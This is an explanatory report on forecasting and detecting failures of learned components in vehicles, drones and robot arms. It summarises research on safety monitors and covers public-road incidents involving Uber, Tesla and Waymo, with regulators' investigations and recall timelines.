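Lead time depends on which event counts as the failure. In the driving example, with the car at 50 km/h and the pedestrian 40 metres away, there are three candidates:

- The wrong prediction comes at time zero, when the detector first misses the pedestrian.
- The point of no return, which is the deadline for an alert, comes about 1.4 seconds later.
- The violation of the safety requirement, here the collision itself, comes 2.9 seconds after the first miss if the car doesn't brake.

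An alert after 0.45 seconds, like the lidar monitor's, is too late to predict the miss, but it comes 0.9 seconds before the deadline and 2.4 seconds before the collision. An alert after 1.5 seconds comes 1.4 seconds before the collision, which is too late to prevent it. With the same brakes as before, an alert must come at least 1.5 seconds before a collision at 50 km/h, or 2.5 seconds at 100 km/h, to be useful.

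Safety violations are usually easier to forecast than wrong predictions, because a vehicle takes time to move from a safe position to a dangerous one, whereas a detector can fail from one frame to the next. Many wrong predictions do no harm. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance from it.

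### Forecasting a safety measure

Earlier misbehaviour predictors mostly looked for inputs on which the model was likely to be wrong. SelfOracle, as Sharifi and colleagues describe it, reconstructs the camera image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. ThirdEye calculates a confidence score from maps of the image areas that most influence the driving network, and compares it with a threshold learned from earlier simulated drives. Both systems are now dated, as are the 2024 experiments of Sharifi and colleagues, but those experiments show in detail how to forecast a violation directly.

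Their main test case is software that steers an aircraft along a runway's centreline while it taxis. A small neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading. One safety requirement is that the aircraft stays within 5 metres of the line. If c_t is its actual distance from the line in metres at time t, the safety measure is

y_t = |c_t| − 5,

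and a value of zero or more is a violation. A forecasting network receives the recent values of y, the taxiing network's recent estimates, and fixed facts about the run, such as the time of day, the cloud cover and the starting position. It doesn't need the taxiing network's weights or training data, which is useful to a manufacturer that buys its perception software from a supplier.

For each second up to a chosen horizon, the forecaster produces a probability distribution for y. The monitor raises an alert if a chosen quantile of the distribution reaches zero at any of those seconds. Suppose the aircraft is 3.8 metres from the line, so y is −1.2. If the median forecasts for the next three seconds are −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3, a monitor that uses the median raises no alert. If the 99.5th percentiles are −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, a monitor that uses the 99.5th percentile raises one. It does so whenever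 the forecast probability of a violation is at least 0.5 per cent at any of those seconds, while the threshold is 50 per cent for a monitor that uses the median.

Sharifi and colleagues forecast failures three seconds ahead, which they consider the minimum time a person needs to take control at 30 miles an hour. They trained the forecasters on 1,996 taxiing runs in a flight simulator and, separately, on 175 short simulated stretches of a car keeping its lane. The table gives the results for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which was generally the most accurate of the four networks they compared at this horizon.

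| Requirement | Violations caught, median | Alerts that were right, median | Violations caught, 99.5th percentile | Alerts that were right, 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 98.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° of the centreline | 61.8% | 80.4% | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of the centreline | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

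Using the tail of the distribution catches more violations but also causes more false alarms. For the aircraft's heading, more than two-thirds of the alerts were false.

The results for the aircraft's distance from the line probably overstate how well the monitor forecasts. The published error counts imply that a violation followed about 49,000 forecasts across roughly 1,040 runs, or about 47 per run. The tested part of each run lasted only about 40 seconds on average, with one forecast a second, so in most of these runs the aircraft was probably beyond the limit for nearly the whole test. This fits Sharifi and colleagues' observation that the software often followed an imaginary line parallel to the real one. Since the monitor receives the current distance, it can easily predict that an aircraft already too far from the line will still be too far away a second later. Heading violations were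 much shorter, following only about five forecasts per run, so they are a better test of whether the monitor can predict a violation that hasn't started.

None of the figures measures how many alerts came in time. An alert one second before a violation counts the same as one three seconds before it, but the car at 50 km/h needs 1.5 seconds of warning. A longer horizon would allow more lead time, but the best overall accuracy was lower at 12 seconds than at three.

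The forecast took about 2 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Sharifi and colleagues did not test it on the kind of computer a vehicle would carry. Even on a vehicle's computer, computing time would probably matter less than the one-second interval between new readings.

The test conditions were also favourable. Both systems ran only in simulators, and the forecasters trained on the first part of each run and predicted the last part, so they were never tested on a completely new run. The method also requires a measure of safety that the vehicle can obtain while moving. Satellite navigation can supply the distance from a centreline. For a pedestrian, the measure might be the time to collision, which the paper suggests estimating with a front radar. If both the camera and the radar miss the pedestrian, the forecaster has no distance to use.

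### Robot arms that keep trying

Recent work forecasts failures in robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An attempt to stack blocks can last ten seconds or more, so an alert may come well before the attempt ends. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activity each time the model chooses its next movements. A small network converts this activity into a risk score, and the monitor raises an alert when the highest score so far in the attempt crosses a threshold.

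Engineers normally train such a monitor once and then leave it unchanged. Jadhav and colleagues keep most of the network fixed but refit its last layer after every attempt, using only whether the attempt succeeded. They adjust the alert threshold only after successes, raising it by 0.045 if the attempt triggered an alert, which must have been false, and lowering it by 0.005 if it didn't. These adjustments balance when one success in ten triggers a false alarm, which is the target rate. In one test, adjusting the threshold after failures as well cut false alarms from 8.2 to 0.5 per cent of successes, but it also cut the share of failures flagged from 94 to 29 per cent.

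In the simulations, every failed attempt ran until a time limit, so a monitor could catch failures just by waiting until an attempt had taken unusually long. On one set of tasks, a time threshold alone would have flagged every failure, with false alarms on 10.1 per cent of successes. Jadhav and colleagues therefore count an alert as early only if it comes sooner than the shortest successful attempt at the same task took to finish.

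Their main benchmark was LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. They changed the lighting, the objects, the camera position and the wear on the robot without signalling the changes to the monitor. The updated monitor raised an early alert on 48 per cent of failing attempts, compared with 39 per cent for the frozen version. It also raised early false alarms on fewer successful attempts, 7.3 per cent compared with 9.0 per cent.

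Over complete attempts, the updated monitor's false-alarm rate was 8.2 to 8.9 per cent across the sets of tasks. When the lighting and the objects changed together, it rose to between 19 and 37 per cent, worse than the frozen monitor's 14 to 28 per cent. Such combined changes are common outside a laboratory. Nightfall, for example, dims the light and changes the traffic.

Jadhav and colleagues caution that an early alert may still come after the failure has become unrecoverable. If a robot drops a glass after two seconds and the fastest successful attempt takes twelve, an alert at eight seconds counts as early even though the glass is already broken. The 48 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of failures that an alert before the shortest success time could have prevented.

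Each call to the monitor took 2.18 milliseconds on one processor core of a small onboard computer, or 0.44 per cent of the half second between calls.

The evidence from real robots is weaker. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of robot arms under four models. After an unannounced switch to another task or model version, the updated monitor's AUROC was 0.656 and the frozen monitor's was 0.536, close to chance. The study had too few calibration runs to set a threshold for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, so it gives no false-alarm rate for real robots.

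### Keeping a fallback available while a slow monitor works

A large language model can judge strange situations that a simple detector can only flag as unusual, but it may take several seconds to answer. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe how a drone can use one without flying into danger in the meantime:

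1. A fast detector compares each observation with stored observations from normal flights. This takes about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer.
2. If the observation is unusual, the drone sends a description of the scene to a language model, which decides whether to carry on or to use a fallback, such as landing in a field.
3. While the drone waits, its planner allows only movements that keep every fallback on offer within reach.
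4. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its task or flies to the chosen fallback.

In the third step, the planner calculates a path to each fallback and requires all the paths to begin with the same K seconds of movement, where K is the longest time the language model may take. The paths can separate only after the model's answer has arrived. The drone usually slows down so that it can still reach every fallback.

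The same idea would work in a car. Suppose a fast detector raises an alert when a pedestrian is 40 metres away, and the language model needs 3.1 seconds to answer. At a constant 50 km/h, the car would hit her before the answer arrived. If the car instead responds to the alert by braking moderately, at 2.3 m/s² after the usual half-second delay, it will have slowed to about 28 km/h when the answer arrives and can still stop just short of her with full braking. If the alert was false, the car has lost only a few seconds.

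In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback chosen by the language model when it used Sinha and colleagues' planner. It did so in 23 per cent of cases with a planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the language model's delay, and in 15 per cent with one that looked for a path only after the danger was clear. Sinha and colleagues also prove that the drone reaches the chosen fallback within a fixed time of the fast detector's alert. The proof assumes that a feasible plan exists at the start, that the drone moves as its mathematical model predicts, and that the language model's answer arrives within the time limit K.

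The assumption about K is hard to satisfy. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but in timing tests for the real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. Those models are long outdated, but a slow network connection can delay any model that runs on a remote server. Sinha and colleagues leave open how the system should choose a fallback if time runs out.

The proof also does not cover whether the language model chooses correctly. In a test on unusual air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 classified 11 per cent of the dangerous ones as harmless. If the fast detector finds nothing unusual, the language model never processes the scene.

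Later work does more of the slow reasoning before the alert. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a drone on a normal flight occasionally uses a vision-language model to mark possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, and stores their coordinates. Another model lists kinds of danger in advance, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alert, the planner can use the stored places immediately and avoid areas whose descriptions resemble a listed danger. This shortens the reaction to an alert, but a separate monitor still has to raise the alert.

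### Failures that nobody has recorded

A forecaster trained on past failures, like a learned error monitor, may miss a new kind of failure. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts require a large and varied collection of violations. How much this matters depends on whether the new failure develops gradually and whether one occurrence would be tolerable.

Forecasting the consequence instead of the cause helps with gradual failures. When an aircraft drifts off the centreline, y rises whether the cause is glare, a dirty lens or something nobody has thought of. The forecaster may misjudge how fast y will rise, but there is still a warning sign to detect. There is no such sign when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector misses her from the start.

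Another approach is to learn only from normal operation, as the fast detector on the drone does. In a simulated driving test, the best version flagged 95 per cent of anomalous scenes and 5 per cent of normal ones. It worked from the simulator's correct list of objects, so the test did not cover objects that a real detector would miss. A version that worked directly from camera images flagged 86 per cent of anomalous scenes, with the same false-positive rate. When its stored examples came only from other routes, that rate rose to 57 per cent because it treated new scenery as an anomaly.

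Jadhav and colleagues compared their monitor with a simpler one that measures only how unusual the robot model's activity is. The simpler monitor did better on one set of tasks, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.748, but worse on LIBERO-10, with 0.663 against 0.736. Examples of failure therefore help with some tasks and not others, and engineers may not know in advance whether they will help with a given task.

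A monitor can also learn from new failures, but only after they occur. In the recorded robot runs, updating the monitor brought no gain during the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 the AUROC was 0.71 with updating and 0.51 without. Early failures may be acceptable for a robot that stacks blocks, but not for a car that could hit pedestrians. If a fallback stops the vehicle, it is also unclear whether the alert was right, because nobody sees what would have happened without the stop.

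Listing dangers in advance means a system does not have to experience them first. Ganai and colleagues give the example of a person on a ladder, which their system flags as a possible injury even though people and ladders each appear separately in its safe data. Accuracy depends heavily on the model that compares descriptions. On data from a walking robot, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on dangerous descriptions and on safe ones) ranged from 66 to 90 per cent across three such models. The best model still missed 18 per cent of the dangerous descriptions. The descriptions also depend on the robot's object detector, so they omit any pedestrian it fails to detect.

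## What happened in vehicles on public roads

Public records show that errors in real vehicles are detected on two timescales. After a crash, investigators can count the seconds between the first wrong output and the alert. When a company's cars repeat a mistake that no onboard system flags, people outside the cars have to notice it, which takes days or weeks.

### Tempe, 2018: 5.4 seconds from detection to alert

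On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h (45 mph), and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Predicted path |
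|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed |
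| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds |

Radar and lidar had both detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, and the system reported no failures during the trip, but its software mishandled the detections. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. When it briefly kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it assumed that she would travel along the lane like other traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had kept that label long enough to observe her speed.

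At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that she was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. This counted as an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it did this because it was worried about false alarms and unnecessary violent manoeuvres. No alert sounded at the start of that second. By the end of it, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before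 impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The detection latency was 5.4 seconds, measured from the radar's first wrong label, and the car travelled about 104 metres in that time. Classification and path prediction took 4.4 seconds, and the suppression took the remaining second.

The suppression has attracted much of the attention, but removing it would not have been enough. Under Uber's own limits on braking, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency a second after that point. If it had braked immediately, a rough calculation gives an impact at 50 to 56 km/h instead of 63. An immediate alert to the operator would also have come too late. If she needed two seconds to look up and brake, and then braked as hard as the police found the car could on that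 road, the alert had to come about three seconds before impact. (The woman was still walking, so a smaller loss of speed might have let her clear the car's path.)

A check for changes of class, like those of Kang and colleagues, might have met that deadline, because the classification had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. But nobody has published how often the system also changed its labels for harmless objects, so alerting the operator whenever an object's label changed twice might have caused frequent false alarms.

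The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², slowing that much takes about 3.6 metres, and a complete stop takes about 4.1 metres.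 If Waymo's account is right, the car took almost no time to detect her, and only a lower approach speed would have helped. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining how the car should behave near schools.

### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the camera's view and warn the driver.

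NHTSA opened an investigation of this monitor in October 2024, after four reported crashes. By March 2026, when the agency moved the case to a more thorough stage, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the monitor detected nothing or left the driver too little time to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

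That is far too late, because a driver at 100 km/h needs the alert about four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, given the two-second reaction and hard braking assumed earlier.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash to NHTSA and exactly seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. When NHTSA opened the new stage of its investigation, it extended its concern to the updated monitor and added six recent incidents for analysis. It had no information on when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

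In July 2026, the agency asked Tesla for the timing that the public record lacks. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests four intervals, for each kind and severity of poor visibility in which the system disengages:

- from when the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage
- from initial detection until any alert to the driver
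- from the alert until the system disengages

The decision and the alert both follow recognition, so the intervals overlap and adding up all four would overstate the delay. The delay before the driver is warned is the first interval plus the third. It starts with the glare or fog rather than the first faulty prediction, which may come later if visibility remains good enough for FSD for a while. The first interval will be the hardest to measure because someone has to find its start in recordings, as with a first faulty prediction.

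NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all and how long before each crash the last visibility alert came. It requests the monitor's counts of correct and false detections, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A driver who is looking elsewhere may not notice a silent yellow message, in which case showing it sooner would not give them more time to react.

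Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. On its website, it requires active supervision and says in small print that FSD does not make the car autonomous. In April 2025 it also said that a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA asks Tesla whether such statements are accurate, along with bolder ones such as Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, unless it obtained an extension. NHTSA's letter and its two summaries of the case contain no values for any of the four intervals.

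### School buses that Waymo's cars passed

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly predict that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way. Waymo adds that no collision resulted and that the sensors for avoiding people kept working.

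None of the cross-sensor checks would have caught this error, because the camera and lidar could agree about the bus while the prediction of intent was wrong. The car behaved consistently with that prediction. In its filing, Waymo left blank the field for any warning that can occur. The correct answers came from outside the car, from bus cameras and police citations, and they arrived late, as do the labels that drift detectors need.

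| Date | Event | Days since first known incident |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which most cars receive in mid-September | −33 |
| 22 September | First known incident | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software fix, having identified the cause that month | 38 |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all 3,067 vehicles | 44 to 56 |
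| 2 December | Waymo decides on a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Date of the recall report | 79 |
| 19 December | A car passes another bus in Austin, Texas | 88 |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Further incidents in Austin | 112 and 114 |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked | 410 |

The starting date is not certain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases that the city's schools had recorded since May, so some may have happened before the release that Waymo blames. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that a media report prompted the investigation, and that earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

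The filing mentions no restriction on service while engineers worked on the fix. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cites 19 incidents in Austin and asks whether Waymo had stopped operating at the times when children travel, as the school district had requested. The district was still making that request in January. By then it had counted 23 incidents, according to Blad.

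Waymo first said that the fix had worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, but that the district counted five more incidents in November, after the update. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes video of the December case, which happened more than a month after the last car had received the fix. The NTSB is investigating the January incidents.

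NHTSA's recall query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, according to the agency, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the incidents continued over the winter and then stopped. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that it aims to identify what caused the later incidents, which may have a different cause from the earlier ones.

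### One fault in 3,067 cars

Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Spread over 3,067 cars and 50 days, that is one citation per 12,800 days of operation, so a single car would have collected one about every 35 years. The fleet collected one every four days. The true number of illegal passes was higher, since not every one led to a citation, but the comparison holds for any rare error. If each of N cars makes the error at a rate r, and the company needs a time T to correct it, the expected number of errors is

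N × r × T.

Cars with the same software share its faults, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding does not spread to 3,000 others overnight. An error that lasts a few seconds in one car can therefore recur across the fleet for weeks. How long road users are exposed to the fault then depends on how quickly the company recognises the pattern, and a faster on-board computer does not shorten that time.

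A fleet also makes such errors easier to find. A monitor that follows a single car could not detect a change in how often something happens if it happens only once in 35 years. Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which their cars passed school buses. This analysis was a case of drift detection on pooled data. Once they had a fix, they could install it in every car within 12 days.

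Testing a release on a small part of the fleet limits N, but it may also hide the fault. At the citation rate above, a trial of 150 cars for four weeks would have had only about a 28 per cent chance of producing a citation. It is similarly hard to check whether a fix has worked. With citations arriving every four days on average, a gap of 12 or 13 days would occur about 5 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen by 90 per cent, Waymo would have needed about four months without a citation, or longer if that period included school holidays, but its cars were passing buses again well before then.

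### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. The company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, describes six events in Phoenix in which the cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the filing's account of seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area that drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

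| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first known incident |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a construction zone in Phoenix | 0 |
| 19 April | Five more entries in Phoenix | 8 |
| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee begins its review, which leads to freeway restrictions in Phoenix | 9 |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | 37 |
| 19 May | Waymo takes its cars off freeways | 38 |
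| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall | 58 |
| 13 June | NHTSA's data list the report as received | 63 |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software | 66 |
| November | California bars the cars from its freeways, and Waymo issues another recall | over 200 |

The date of the recall decision comes from The Washington Times (2026). The entries for 13 and 16 June come from a copy of NHTSA's recall data, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), which gives the number of vehicles as 3,871.

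Waymo acted within a day of each cluster of incidents. However, EVwire reports that the April restriction applied only to Phoenix, and cars elsewhere kept using freeways with the same software for another four weeks. The clusters also show the effect of a fault shared across cars. Five cars made the error on one day in April and seven on one day in May, so most of the errors had already happened by the time a committee could meet. The public learned of the construction-zone incidents even later. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that Waymo did not disclose them when it suspended freeway driving in May.

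The June software did not end the problem. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. It said three had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports these details and Waymo's response. The company said that the circumstances were unusual, that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem, and that recalls were a standard part of its approach to safety.

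Waymo filed the new freeway recall within days of the ban, along with another for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 4,488 vehicles, though at least one press report gave the June figure of 3,871. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that 11 entries into closed lanes led to the new recall, and that Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways because it had no final fix.

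A company can recognize a failure much more quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross, and the software slowed the car without stopping it. Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather the same day and began a recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A car in deep water is hard to overlook, whereas a car that passes a school bus continues its trip, and someone has to check a recording to learn that anything went wrong.

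### When companies have to report

Two federal duties apply in these cases, and neither sets a time limit for noticing a fault. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Since an amendment in June 2025, they have had to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or involves a pedestrian, within five days of learning of it. Operators of driverless cars report less serious crashes monthly. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on 23 January 2026, the day it happened, and filed the required report on 28 January.

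The order covers crashes, so a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not trigger it. Such errors reach the regulator through the recall rules, which require a manufacturer to report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. Waymo made that determination 71 days after the first known school bus incident and 58 days after the first known freeway incident.

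The crash order's deadline also depends on what the company knows. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 seven months later, but the delay alone does not show when Tesla learned of it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

### The faults that stay private

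These cases don't show what share of dangerous faults a monitor catches before the deadline, P(T ≤ D) in the earlier notation. When a monitor detects glare early and the driver takes over, there is no crash to report and usually no public record. Nine crashes with late or missing alerts could come from a monitor that fails nine times in ten or from one that fails nine times in 100,000.

For the same reason, the record can't be used to rank the companies. Waymo owns its cars and can search their data, and its filings give dates that are missing from Tesla's case. The kinds of error that become public also depend on who is watching. Many school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and crews at a construction zone will notice a taxi among the cones. If a car misjudges a cyclist on an otherwise empty street, the error may go unnoticed unless the company finds it in its own recordings.

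The direction of the bias is uncertain too. The record omits successful alerts, which makes monitors look worse than they are, but it also omits unflagged faults that did no harm because the road was clear, which makes monitors look better. NHTSA has requested counts of correct and missed detections from Tesla, which would fill part of this gap for one monitor if they become public.
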